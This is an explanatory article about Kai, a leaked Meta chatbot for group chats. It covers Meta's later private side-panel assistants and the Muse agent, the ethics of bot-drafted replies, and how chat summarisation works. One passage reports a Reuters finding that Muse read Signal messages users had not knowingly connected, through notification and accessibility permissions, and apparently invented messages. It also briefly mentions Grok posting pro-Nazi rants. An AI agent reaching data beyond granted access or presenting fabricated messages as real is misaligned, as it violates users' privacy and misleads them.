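# Kai, Meta's reported AI chatbot for group chats

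## What was reported about Kai in February 2026

Kai is an unreleased chatbot for group chats that Meta appears to have been building in early 2026. A group member would ask it questions in a private panel beside the chat, and it would answer from the group's messages without the other members seeing the exchange. The app researcher Alessandro Paluzzi revealed it in February 2026 by posting screenshots on Threads, Meta's social network. As of early December 2026, Meta has not announced a product called Kai, and what is publicly known about it comes from those screenshots.

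Technology sites soon reported the find. Social Media Today, a trade publication, described it most fully and asked Meta about it. Amonimo (2026), in *Meta is working on Kai, a Group Chat AI*, covered it for the African site Techsoma on 9 February. Adam Lobo TV, a small blog, quoted a line from Paluzzi's post in a short item, *Instagram Reportedly Working on “Kai” AI Assistant for Private Chats*. All three describe the same set of images and cite only Paluzzi for what Kai would do, so their agreement adds little.

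### What the screenshots show

In the first image, as Social Media Today described it, Kai would use the group's own messages to catch a member up on what they had missed while offline, find mentions in the chat and remind them of a meeting place. According to Amonimo, a member could also look up products.

"Mentions" is ambiguous here. It may mean messages that tag the member by name, which an ordinary text search can find, or any reference to a subject, however the writer phrased it. Social Media Today wrote of looking up "mentions and key terms", which suggests a plain text search. Amonimo imagined a harder case, a message such as "same spot as last time", where the bot would have to work out which spot the writer meant. That example is Amonimo's own, and nothing in the coverage indicates that Paluzzi's images show Kai handling a case like it.

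According to a second image, Kai could also generate pictures and help a member compose replies. Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, had already been making images in chats since 2023, and Amonimo notes that Meta already promoted writing help in WhatsApp. WhatsApp also had message summaries. Kai differed in combining these functions in a bot made for group chats, and in where members would talk to it.

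Kai would reportedly answer in a private panel, which Social Media Today called a "sidebar chat", where only the person asking would see the question and the answer. By contrast, Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), the launch announcement for Meta AI, gave the example of a group of friends choosing a hiking trail near Santa Cruz, with the assistant posting options into the chat for all of them to see. Kai's panel would be hidden from the other members, but that does not establish what Meta could read or keep.

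A bot like this almost certainly runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers based on the text it is given. The model has no information about a particular group until the surrounding software sends it some of the group's messages along with a member's question. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A busy group can write more than that in a few years, so another part of the system has to choose which messages the model receives. The screenshots don't show how Kai would make that choice.

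### Which app the screenshots come from

Social Media Today and Amonimo attribute Kai to Meta without tying it to one app. Adam Lobo TV names Instagram and cites a Threads post by Paluzzi as saying the feature would let users "privately ask AI about your chats". The blog is small and its item undated, but naming Instagram fits Paluzzi's habit of naming the app first. Paluzzi's June 2023 post about an earlier Meta chatbot opened with "#Instagram is working on". The other two reports mention other Meta apps but don't link Kai to them. Social Media Today questions how useful AI tools are on Facebook or in Messenger as part of a complaint about Meta's overall AI push, and Amonimo discusses features that Meta had already released on WhatsApp. Kai is most likely an Instagram feature, but Meta has not confirmed this.

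Which app Kai runs in matters because of end-to-end encryption, under which only the members' devices, and not the company carrying the message, can decrypt it. WhatsApp encrypts personal chats this way by default. A bot on Meta's servers could read a WhatsApp group only if a member's phone passed the messages on, and Meta built a system called Private Processing for such cases. Meta ended end-to-end encrypted direct messages on Instagram on 8 May 2026, as Truță (2026) reported in *Instagram Drops Encrypted DMs*, and can now access the content of private chats there. Kai's access to people's messages would therefore differ between the two apps even if its panel and buttons were the same, and there is no evidence that WhatsApp's protections apply to it.

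### What the coverage guessed

Social Media Today went beyond the images on two points and presented both as guesses. The first was that Kai would "presumably" keep private chat data separate from the user's main profile. Social Media Today reasoned that some people would feel uneasy about a bot that analyses their group discussions, and that a separate bot might reassure them that their chats stay apart from the Meta AI assistant found in all of Meta's apps.

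A separate name and panel don't show whether Meta keeps Kai's data separate, though that could be a reason for a company to want a second bot. Separation depends on where Meta stores the data and which of its other systems may use them, and the descriptions of Paluzzi's images give no information about storage.

The site's second guess was that the name "Kai" is a play on "AI", or possibly a nod to Kai Lenny, the surfer who has been teaching Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ride waves.

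Social Media Today asked Meta for more information and a possible release date, but its article includes no reply from the company. The site wrote that Kai was so far "only in internal development", which is best read as its own description of a feature that ordinary users could not open. Amonimo also found no release date, and Adam Lobo TV called Kai a leak rather than an official announcement.

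### How researchers find features before release

Paluzzi's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub describes a mobile developer living near Rome who reverse engineers Android apps as a hobby to discover hidden features. This usual method doesn't require an employee to pass documents to an outsider, though the word "leak" suggests that. No report explains how the Kai screenshots were obtained, but reverse engineering is the obvious candidate.

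People can find such features because Meta ships them in its apps before turning them on. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by Meta engineers, describes the system the company has used since 2015 to control its apps remotely. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer, Alice, adds an experimental button. She puts the finished code into the app's next public release, behind a test that reads a setting called "isEnabled". While the setting is "false", the app runs the old code, so people who install the update have the new button's code on their phones but don't see the button. Alice then changes the setting to "true" on Meta's servers for 0.01% of users. Their phones fetch the new value and the button appears without another update. If the button causes crashes on some old version of Android, Alice turns it off for the people affected.

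The Android version of Meta's largest app had 26,770 of these settings, called parameters, when Guo and colleagues counted, and 69% of them were simple yes-or-no values. Meta's developers changed more than 2,700 parameter values on an average workday. Many parameters have nothing to do with hidden features. Some, for instance, only tune how much data an app loads in advance. But about two thirds were for feature rollouts or A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions so that the company can compare the results. Meta (2024) describes the same system and says its uses include controlling "who has access to the feature while it's under development". According to Guo and colleagues, the first people to get access are often Meta's own employees. This is one way a feature can be in internal use while its code is on phones around the world.

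Researchers look for unreleased features in an app's files. 9to5Google, a news site that regularly does this with Google's apps, has explained that they download the app's installation package, unpack it with a free tool and read the file that contains the on-screen text. Text for a button that no user has seen suggests that a new feature is coming. Sometimes the researcher can also switch on the hidden feature and take screenshots of it.

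Jane Manchun Wong made this kind of work widely known in the late 2010s. CNN's *This 24-year-old finds unreleased features in your favorite apps* (2019) describes Wong searching the code of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Airbnb and Pinterest in her free time. In BBC's *Jane Manchun Wong*, Wong explains that companies put experimental features into the public version of an app, turn them on for certain users, and then turn them on for everyone at launch. Meta's engineers later published the same account of how these switches work.

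Companies can also hide unreleased features. Wong told the BBC that Instagram held back the code for its video service IGTV until half an hour before the announcement, and indicated that people like her were the reason. Facebook added code that stopped Wong from taking further screenshots of its unreleased dating service. The lack of later sightings of Kai is therefore weak evidence that Meta dropped it, since the company could have moved the work out of the public app or renamed it.

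### What a find cannot show

A screenshot made in this way is good evidence that someone at the company designed and built a screen, but much weaker evidence about anything behind it. The language model that would answer Kai's questions need not be on the phone, and a reader can't tell from a panel which model it is or how good it is. Rules on how long Meta keeps a question, or whether it may train on the answer, are set in policies and server systems and might not appear in the app's interface. A researcher can also open a screen whose buttons do nothing yet because the software behind them isn't finished. The reports on Kai describe what the bot would do, but none describes anyone trying it on a real conversation.

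Even the details visible in a screenshot are provisional. In an example by Guo and colleagues, Alice doesn't know the best colour and size for a button, so different groups of users see different versions until one performs best. The wording in a screenshot, including the product's name, may also be one of several drafts.

Finding an unreleased feature also doesn't show when it will launch, or whether it will launch at all. In the invented example that Guo and colleagues use to illustrate how development at Meta works, Alice deletes the button after months of A/B testing show that it harms the company's business metrics. Most users never knew it existed. Real examples are easy to find. Wong found a Facebook map that showed where a user's friends were nearby, and the BBC reported that it quickly disappeared. A Facebook page listing public wi-fi networks also disappeared soon after Wong tweeted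 about it.

### Paluzzi's record: the "AI Agents" of 2023

An earlier case that closely resembles Kai can help readers judge how far to trust Paluzzi's finds. On 5 June 2023, Paluzzi posted that Instagram was working on bringing "AI Agents" into people's chats, with 30 personalities to choose from. The Decoder's *Leak reveals Meta's chatbot plans for Instagram* reproduces the post and adds that Meta declined to comment. AI Business' *Developer Discovers Instagram Is Building an AI Chatbot* reported that Paluzzi found the feature by reverse engineering Instagram's code. According to The Independent's *Instagram plans ChatGPT-style AI chatbot with multiple personalities*, the screenshots invited users to "Chat with 30 AI personalities and find which one you like the best". The article also said that Instagram seldom talks about unreleased products. Social Media Today reported at the time that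 typing "@ai" in a chat would call up the bot, which would advise users on how to write better messages.

Less than four months later, Meta launched Meta AI and a cast of AI characters, some played by celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Naomi Osaka.

| | Screenshots, June 2023 | Launch, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "AI Agents", "Chat with an AI" | Meta AI, plus characters with names of their own |
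| Number | 30 personalities | 28 characters besides Meta AI |
| Apps | Instagram | WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, as a beta in the United States |
| Call in a chat | "@ai" | "@MetaAI" |
| Tasks | Answers, advice, help with writing messages | Answers with live web search, image generation; no writing help in the announcement |

Paluzzi was right on the main point that chatbots with a choice of personalities would soon arrive in Instagram's chats. The number of personalities was off by one or two, depending on whether Meta AI counts as one. Meta dropped the label "AI Agents", the launch covered two apps that the post had not mentioned, and the announcement left out one of the promised tasks. Engadget's *Instagram may roll out its own AI chatbot in the near future* reports that Paluzzi had also spotted signs of paid verification in Instagram a couple of weeks before Meta announced it.

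The 2023 chatbot was not hard to predict, though. Zuckerberg had said in February 2023 that a team was working on "AI personas" for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, as Engadget recalled, so anyone who read the news could have expected some kind of chatbot. Paluzzi contributed the details, which is where the screenshots differed from what Meta launched. Two well-publicised hits are also not enough to calculate a success rate, because a feature that quietly disappears seldom gets a follow-up article.

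This record makes it likely that the Kai screens were real and that Meta was working on a private assistant for group chats in February 2026. It gives much less reason to expect a product with that name and those functions in that app. Ten months have passed since then, compared with fewer than four for the "AI Agents". Meanwhile, Meta has tested similar features under other names. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* mentioned a trial in which people ask Meta AI about their group chats, and WABetaInfo, a site that tracks WhatsApp's development, described a WhatsApp feature called Side Chat that helps a member catch up on missed messages or draft a reply. Meta has not said whether either began as Kai.

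## The private side panel and what Meta has tested since

Meta already had a bot for group chats when the Kai screenshots appeared. A member who types "@Meta AI" gets an answer that everyone in the chat can read. Kai would have moved that exchange into a private side panel. Since May 2026, Meta has tested or announced several products that also hide the exchange from the group.

### A bot in the chat and a bot beside it

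Suppose eight friends are planning a weekend away, and one of them, Ana, wants to know which campsites near the coast open in March. To ask the tagged bot, she writes "@Meta AI" and her question as an ordinary message, which the other seven see. The app also passes the message to Meta AI, whose answer appears in the same chat and stays in its history. A friend who knows that one of the campsites has closed can say so, and anyone can ask a follow-up question.

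With a side panel, Ana opens a separate view from inside the chat and types a question there, such as "What did we decide about the campsite?" The app has to send the bot some of the group's messages along with her question. The answer appears only in Ana's panel. Nothing enters the group chat unless she copies it there or sends a reply the bot drafted.

The two designs also differ in how much of the conversation the bot receives. Tagging the bot on WhatsApp appears to share very little of the chat. ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* cites a company website that distinguishes messages people share with Meta AI from their other personal chats, which stay end-to-end encrypted. How much the bot receives on Instagram is less clear. TechIssuesToday's *Meta is coming for your Instagram DMs to train its AI*, an undated article on a small site, describes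 a notice telling users that anyone in a chat can share its messages and photos with Meta AI. The notice promoted summaries of unread chats, which require far more of the conversation than answering a single tagged question.

The side panel is more private for Ana, since the friends never learn what Ana asked, but it can be less private for the friends, because their messages may go to the bot without any sign of it in the chat. When somebody tags a bot instead, the friends can see that it is in use and what it has been asked.

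Mistakes are also harder to catch in the private panel. If a tagged bot gives the wrong day for the trip, seven people can correct it, but only Ana sees the panel's answer to her, so she may go on the wrong day. A member who asks for a summary would find it hard to spot errors because they missed the messages it covers.

But a bot that answers in public has drawbacks too. A summary that only one person needs clutters the chat for everyone else, and some questions are embarrassing to ask in front of a group, such as who someone is when everyone else seems to know them. A bad answer also reaches more people. Engadget raised this worry about another Meta test, in which Meta AI replies publicly to posts on Threads. The site cited Grok, the chatbot on X, which has posted pro-Nazi rants, and asked whether users might manipulate Meta's bot in a similar way.

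### The test of May 2026

On 12 May 2026, three months after Paluzzi's post, Meta disclosed that it was testing "side chats", a private panel for group chats. The disclosure was one sentence in an update to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's page about the language model that now powers Meta AI. A member taps the Meta AI icon in a group conversation and privately receives an answer "grounded in what your group is discussing". According to Engadget, the exchange takes place in a separate Meta AI chat that only the person asking can see.

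It is less clear which apps the test covered. Meta wrote that Muse Spark was starting to improve Meta AI across WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and then that it was testing new experiences "here too". The test may have included Instagram, where Kai would most likely appear, but Meta didn't say so explicitly. Engadget wrote of group chats "on WhatsApp and other apps" and didn't name the others.

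If members of the public were already trying side chats when Meta disclosed the test on 12 May, they were more likely using Instagram or Messenger than WhatsApp. Meta announced a side panel for WhatsApp the next day and said it would arrive "in the coming months". WABetaInfo reported in June that the first small group of WhatsApp users was getting it. But Meta may have meant a test among its own employees, in which case we can't tell from the dates which app it used.

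Meta did not list the functions of side chats, the countries where it was testing them or the number of testers. It gave more detail about the public bot on Threads, which it announced in the same update. People can mention the bot's account, @meta.ai, in a post to ask, for instance, why everyone is discussing the World Cup. Engadget listed Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore as the first countries to get the bot, and noted that users can mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts. Meta was therefore testing a public bot for public posts and a private one for group chats at the same time.

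### Side Chat on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp version is called Side Chat. Meta announced it together with Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with Meta AI that the company says it can't read. Side Chat is meant to help with a user's other conversations, which Incognito Chat can't access. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promised help with "any WhatsApp chat", which includes conversations between two people as well as groups, "without disrupting the main conversation". Both features run on Private Processing, Meta's system for handling WhatsApp messages in sealed server hardware.

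WABetaInfo described the working feature in June 2026, when a very small number of people on Android and iOS received it. Their conversations include an option called "Ask privately". Swiping left opens a separate dark screen while the conversation stays in the background. They can then type a question about the chat or choose from a list of suggestions.

The suggestions include a summary of recent messages and tools for writing new ones. A member can also ask for an explanation of something in the chat. Meta AI draws on the conversation directly, so the member doesn't have to copy messages into another window. WABetaInfo doesn't say how far back "recent" goes, which would matter to someone looking for an older message.

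Side Chat can also search the web. A group assistant might need this to answer both of Ana's questions, because the group's messages contain the friends' decision about a campsite but probably not its opening dates. WhatsApp turns web search on by default, but users can switch it off in the settings. According to WABetaInfo, the searches also run through Private Processing, and WhatsApp doesn't link them to the user's account.

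Side Chat never opens by itself, and it is unavailable in chats where members have turned on disappearing messages or a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. According to WABetaInfo, Side Chat stores nothing in any case, so these exclusions are meant to respect members' wishes and aren't technically necessary. A group can therefore keep the panel out, but only by choosing a setting that also does other things.

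Side Chat's status in late 2026 is uncertain. In June, WhatsApp had given no date for a full release, and WABetaInfo couldn't tell what determined who got the feature, though it expected more accounts to receive it over the following weeks. No general release is on record as of early December. WhatsApp has kept changing how people reach Meta AI. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026), published on 4 November, describes a beta version in which users can create several chats with the bot, each with its own name and picture, and find them in the ordinary chat list. These chats are sorted by topic and include only the user and the bot. The article doesn't mention Side Chat, so it doesn't show whether the earlier test continues.

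### Muse in Instagram's direct messages

Meta's most recent step was on Instagram, with Muse, an agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and send email, and it keeps working after its user closes the app. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's data centres. Muse uses the same model as Meta AI, Muse Spark, but is a separate assistant.

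On 24 November 2026 Meta brought Muse into Instagram's direct messages, starting on iOS and Android in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that users first connect their Instagram and Muse accounts, after which Muse appears in the inbox as an ordinary chat thread. The conversation also appears in the Muse app, labelled "side chat". Unlike the panels described above, which appear beside a group chat, this "side chat" is a copy of the user's conversation with Muse.

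Much of what Muse does there involves posts. A user can send it a pair of shoes to find a discount, a recipe video to turn into a shopping list, or a restaurant to add to a travel plan. In the United States and Canada, it can also sort saved posts into folders. *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reports that Instagram will prompt people to use this feature.

For a comparison with Kai, it matters more whether Muse can read a user's other conversations or only what the user sends it. The launch post on Muse's own account mentions only saved posts: "Send it a DM to turn your saves into real plans". Several news reports go further:

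- Tinah F. (2026), in *Meta glisse Muse dans vos messages privés d'Instagram*, cites the technology site TechCrunch for the claim that Muse can help users catch up on exchanges they missed in their other conversations.
- Europa Press' *Meta comienza a integrar su agente de IA Muse en los mensajes* (2026) includes recapping conversations among its uses.
- TechRadar's *Meta slides Muse AI into Instagram direct messages* says that it can "summarize your latest conversations".

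Faisal writes more vaguely that people can ask Muse to catch them up on what they have missed, which might refer to posts.

Muse can therefore probably read at least some other Instagram conversations when its user asks. The reports are not fully independent, since Europa Press also relies on TechCrunch for part of its article. Only Tinah F.'s wording clearly rules out the possibility that Muse just recaps its own earlier conversations with the user. The two-sentence launch post mentions saved posts first, but that doesn't rule out access to other conversations. None of the reports establishes whether Muse can read group chats, how many messages it reads, or whether the other people in a conversation find out.

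Meta promises that people choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation, published a week before the Instagram launch, that gives some reason to ask how well users understand that choice. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees who had used Muse. One employee received a reminder to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that the employee had not knowingly connected. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read Android notifications, which often contain the text of new messages.

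Meta said that the cases were isolated, that many were hallucinations (things the model had made up), and that it had fixed them. This can't fully explain the Signal case, because Reuters reproduced that kind of access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse accessed Signal messages through its permission to read notifications. On a Mac, it used Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools. The attempt didn't work on an iPhone.

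Other posts may describe things Muse made up. In one, Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table in what the employee called "not my conversation". Constantin writes that Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was showing people other users' data or making it up. A member of Meta's AI team suggested that built-in prompts push the agent to start conversations between sessions, and that it responds by inventing messages. An agent with that fault would be unreliable for recaps, because readers couldn't tell an invented message from one they had missed without going back through the chat.

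Muse can also act on Instagram, but nobody has reported that Kai can. Meta says Muse won't send or publish anything without the user's approval. Tinah F. notes that outsiders have yet to verify that such safeguards work.

### How closely the later products match Kai

The table compares Kai's reported functions with those of the three later products. "Not listed" means that descriptions of the product don't mention the function, though the product may still have it.

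| Reported for Kai | Side chats, tested May 2026 | Side Chat on WhatsApp | Muse in Instagram messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the other members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel beside the group chat | Opens from the chat | Yes | No, a separate thread |
| Answers from the group's messages | Yes | Yes | Unclear for groups |
| Catch-up summaries | Not listed | Yes | Reported in the press |
| Finding mentions | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
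| Help with replies | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Making pictures | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Looking up products | Not listed | Possible through web search | Yes |

Side Chat's functions are the closest to Kai's. It combines summaries, reply drafts and questions about the conversation in one private panel, much as Kai would have. But Side Chat is in WhatsApp, and the little evidence about which app Kai was meant for points to Instagram. The side chats of May 2026 may have run on Instagram, though Meta described them too briefly for a close comparison. Muse is on Instagram, but users have to leave the group chat and open another thread to use it.

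No public source identifies any of the three as Kai under a new name. The overlap in functions is weak evidence of a common origin, because summaries and reply drafts are obvious features for such a bot. Kai also had its own name, whereas both side-panel products are called Meta AI. Meta could have dropped the name and kept the panel, or two teams could have built similar panels separately. Telling which happened would require a statement from Meta or an app version in which the old name appears alongside the new feature.

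### Assistants that belong to the whole group

Other companies have made the bot a participant. OpenAI began testing group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, at first in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Up to 20 people share a conversation with one ChatGPT, which follows the discussion and decides when to answer. Members can also call it by name. It receives the whole conversation, as a side panel might, but everyone sees its answers, as with a tagged bot. OpenAI kept each member's personal ChatGPT memory out of these chats so that the bot wouldn't reveal to the group what a member had told it privately.

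In October 2024, Kakao, the South Korean company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk, presented Kanana, an app with two bots. Kana serves a group and remembers only what people write in that group. Nana serves one person and remembers that person's private conversations with it as well as the group chats they take part in. Nana is more like Kai, which would also answer one member using messages that several people wrote. The pairing suggests that a company can offer both a shared and a personal assistant, provided users can keep track of which one they are talking to.

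The task partly determines whether a group does better with one shared assistant or with one for each member. If eight friends each had an agent like Muse and asked it to book the best tent pitch, the agents could compete for the same few places. A single shared agent could make one booking for everyone.

None of Kai's reported functions creates that kind of competition. When a bot tells Ana which campsite the group chose, it uses up nothing the other seven need, and they can all ask the same question.

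A bot that only answers questions might still do some harm if it gave members different accounts of the same discussion. Ana might read that the campsite is settled while a friend reads that it is still undecided, and neither would notice the conflict because their summaries are private. A shared bot at least gives the group a single answer to argue about. The risk of conflicting summaries is a reason for private answers to refer back to the original messages.

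### Replies written with hidden help

A side panel that drafts replies raises a different objection, which is that the other members don't know who wrote what they are reading. Friends usually take a message as the sender's own words. An apology counts for something partly because the person had to think about what they did wrong. If a bot did that thinking, the apology is misleading even when every sentence is true. The panel makes this easier to do and harder to detect. Since the bot has read the conversation, its draft can refer to the right events and match the group's tone, while a draft from an outside chatbot might sound generic.

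The case for such help is partly that people already use spelling correction and suggested words, and ask friends to look over difficult messages, usually without telling the recipient. A bot may also help someone writing in a second language, or someone with dyslexia, express what they mean more accurately. The sender still reads the draft, can change it and decides whether to send it. On this view, the message is the sender's because the sender takes responsibility for it, whoever suggested the words.

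*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on a simpler form of writing help, the short ready-made "smart replies" that messaging apps offer. People who could use them communicated faster and in more positive language, and conversation partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people judged a partner more negatively when they suspected the partner of using the suggestions.

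Both sides can cite these findings. The improvement in how partners saw each other suggests that the help does some good in ordinary conversation. The penalty for suspected use suggests that recipients care who chose the words, and that some would object if they knew. It also gives senders a reason not to mention the help, and a private panel lets them keep it hidden. A full reply drafted from a group's history replaces much more of the sender's writing than a suggested "Sounds good!", so both the benefit and the penalty could be larger.

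The objection is strongest when the recipient treats the writing as evidence of what the sender feels or knows, as with condolences, an apology or a personal reference. It is weak when a bot helps Ana write "Saturday works, I'll bring the stove", because her friends need only the information and her agreement. Nobody has reported that Kai or Side Chat distinguishes between these cases, or that either labels messages the bot helped write. A label would address the concern about deception, but Hohenstein and colleagues' evidence suggests it could also make people think less of a sender who only wanted help with grammar.

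## How a bot summarises missed messages

Meta has not published how Kai would summarise a chat, and the screenshots don't show it. Meta has explained slightly more about Message Summaries, a similar WhatsApp feature from 2025. Users tap a "Summarize privately" banner over their unread messages to get a few bullet points, according to Engadget's *AI-powered chat summaries are coming to WhatsApp*. People in the United States who chat in English got it first. WhatsApp's announcement, *Catch up on conversations with private message summaries*, is mostly about keeping the messages private. The best sources on how such a bot decides what to write are academic papers and other companies' guides, though Kai may combine or skip some of the steps they describe.

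In this invented example, Eli has been offline while four friends write in their group chat. Ana writes "Dinner Friday at Luca's, 7?" and Ben answers "I'm in." Chloe objects, "Luca's is closed Friday. Noodle bar?" Ana replies "ok same time," and Ben adds "sure, I'll pay for everyone lol." Then Dev writes "@Eli can you bring the speaker?" These six messages contain a plan, a change of plan, a joke and a request.

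### Choosing what the model reads

The software begins with the messages Eli hasn't read. Messaging apps already track these to show an unread count, but if Eli opened the chat and closed it without reading, the app may treat all six messages as read. The workplace chat service Slack avoids this problem by letting members summarise the last seven days or, on a computer, any range of dates, instead of only their unread messages. It can also recap a member's chosen channels each morning, covering all the days the member was away.

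Unread messages often make little sense without the ones before them. Suppose Eli had seen Ana's invitation and Ben's answer before going offline. His unread messages would then start with Chloe's objection, and none of them would state the time that Ana's "same time" refers to. A bot that received only those four messages would have to omit the time or guess it.

Min and Song (2026) built a test of this problem in *Don't Scroll Back*. They cut 35 long conversations, some casual and some from workplaces, into stretches of roughly five minutes. In each of the 900 cases, a model had to summarise one stretch. The missing context could be a person or thing that a message only alluded to, a fact about that person or thing, or the reason for something. Conversations had up to 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier messages.

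In this test, sending the model the whole history made the summaries much worse. In the longest conversations, summaries written without any earlier messages included 65% of the important points from the recent messages, compared with 13% for summaries written with the full history. Across all the conversations, about 84% of the missing facts were in the text the models received, so the main problem was that the models failed to use them. Min and Song tested only small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A large current model would probably cope better with a long history, though each summary would cost more to produce.

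Selecting a few earlier messages worked better. In Min and Song's method, a small model marks each recent message that depends on something earlier and writes a search query for what is missing. For Eli, one query would be about when the dinner was. The software searches the history and passes on only the messages that fit best. This recovered 70% of the missing facts, compared with 54% for the best ordinary search and 41% for taking the most recent of the earlier messages. The method took about four seconds, while ordinary search took less than one. A running summary of the chat, updated as new messages arrived, recovered 36% because repeated compression removed details.

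Even when Min and Song supplied exactly the right earlier messages, the summaries reflected them in only 73% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of gap. Language models prepared the reference answers and scored the results, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Separating topics and speakers

Group chats often contain several conversations at once. Researchers call separating them dialogue disentanglement. It involves working out which earlier message each new one answers and grouping the messages accordingly. The bot has to link Ben's "sure" to the noodle bar. If it links it to Luca's, it will report that Ben agreed to dinner at a closed restaurant. Dev's speaker may be for the dinner or for something else, and the six messages don't show which.

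According to *APO-DD* (2026), earlier work showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given carefully refined instructions, could separate conversations far better than older specialised methods. *APO-DD* used software to refine the instructions for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, and these outperformed instructions refined by hand across several topics and chat platforms. A smaller model is useful here because an organisation can run it on its own machines and keep personal messages there.

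*Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) compared how language models and human coders divided high-school students' discussions into threads. The models were good at matching a question to its answer, but did worse when a student resumed an idea after somebody had interrupted with "yeah" or "right". Such interruptions are common in chats between friends. The reply button in messaging apps helps because it records which message a person is answering, but people often don't use it.

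Keeping track of who said what should be easier in a chat than in a recorded meeting because the app records who sent each message. But the sender's name can still be lost if the software rewrites messages before the model summarises them. *GroupMemBench* (2026) describes such a failure in mem0, a tool that extracts short "memories" from a conversation and stores them. One user had asked for something to be aligned with the Finance and Data Engineering teams. The stored memories kept a topic label but lost the user, the request and the two teams. An assistant using those memories then guessed that the teams were "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". Rewriting could similarly reduce Dev's message to "discussion of a speaker" and omit that Eli has to bring it.

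### Writing the summary and linking it to messages

In the simplest design, the software sends the chosen messages to a language model with an instruction to summarise them briefly. More specific instructions can help the model find what matters. *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (2026) includes instructions for briefing someone who is joining a team that ask the model to identify who is steering the work, where members disagree, what has changed and which tasks nobody has taken on. In Eli's chat, looking for changes would help the bot notice the move to the noodle bar, and looking for unclaimed tasks would help it notice the speaker.

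Some systems also write the summary in stages. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the facts in a meeting transcript, each with the context needed to understand it. The model then rated the facts from 1 to 10 for importance, with decisions at the top, and kept about 40% of them. It arranged these in an outline before writing the summary. If this method were applied to Eli's chat, "dinner on Friday at 7 at the noodle bar" would get a 9 or 10, and Ben's joke should drop out.

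The staged summaries were better than those GPT-4o wrote in one step. A language model scored how badly errors harmed each summary on a five-point scale. Across 50 recorded meetings, staging lowered the median score for invented content from 3 to 1, and the score for omissions also fell by two points. When Kirstein and colleagues put all the stages into a single instruction, the omissions score rose to 4. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have less need for separate stages.

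What matters in a catch-up summary also depends on the reader. Dev's request is the most important message for Eli but matters little to Chloe. Kirstein and colleagues had the model answer nine questions about the reader's goals and knowledge before it chose any facts. Five people compared summaries of 20 meetings made this way with summaries tailored by two simpler methods, and typically ranked the nine-question version best. Tailoring is easier to start in a private panel, because the app can identify who opened it and prioritise messages that tag that person. It isn't known whether Kai would do this.

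Finally, a system can show where each statement came from. Slack puts a summary's sources behind an icon labelled "More details". A summary of Eli's dinner needs three sources. Ana's invitation gives the day and time, Chloe's message gives the new place, and Ana's "ok same time" shows that the original time still applies. Linking only the invitation would make a correct summary look wrong, because the invitation names the old place, Luca's.

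Links can also make a wrong summary look right. If the bot reports dinner at Luca's and links to Ana's invitation, Eli will see that Ana did suggest Luca's. Eli would have to read further to discover that the plan had changed. This mistake would be easier to catch if the bot also showed the messages after the linked one.

### A good summary and a bad one

A good summary for Eli might read: "Dinner is on Friday at 7 at the noodle bar, because Luca's is closed. Ben is coming. Dev asked you to bring the speaker."

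A bad summary might read: "Dinner is on Friday at 7 at Luca's. Dev suggested a noodle bar. Ben is paying for everyone." It is shorter than the good summary and just as fluent, but it contains four errors. The bot made them even though nobody in the chat was trying to mislead it.

| Error | In the bad summary | In the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old plan reported | Dinner is at Luca's | Luca's is closed, and Ana and Ben accepted the noodle bar |
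| Wrong speaker | Dev suggested the noodle bar | Chloe suggested it |
| Joke taken literally | Ben is paying for everyone | Ben added "lol" and was very probably joking |
| Request left out | No mention of the speaker | Dev asked Eli to bring it |

Eli would arrive at a closed restaurant without the speaker because the summary gave the old plan and left out the request. Naming Dev instead of Chloe does little harm here, but the same mistake could start a quarrel in a chat about who owes whom money. "Ben joked about paying for everyone" would be a harmless way to report the joke. "Ben said he would pay" would match his words, but Eli might take it seriously and leave the wallet at home.

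### Faithfulness and coverage

Researchers usually score such summaries on at least two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's claims that the messages support. Coverage, which many papers call completeness, is the share of the messages' important points that the summary includes.

The good summary makes six claims: the dinner is on Friday, it is at 7, it is at the noodle bar, Luca's is closed, Ben is coming, and Dev wants Eli to bring the speaker. The messages support all six, so its faithfulness is 6/6, or 100%. To measure coverage, someone has to decide which points are important. Suppose these are the day, the time, the place and Dev's request. The good summary includes all four, so its coverage is 4/4, or 100%.

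The bad summary makes five claims. It gets the day and time right, but it is wrong about the place, who made the suggestion and Ben's payment, so its faithfulness is 2/5, or 40%. It includes two of the four important points, so its coverage is 2/4, or 50%.

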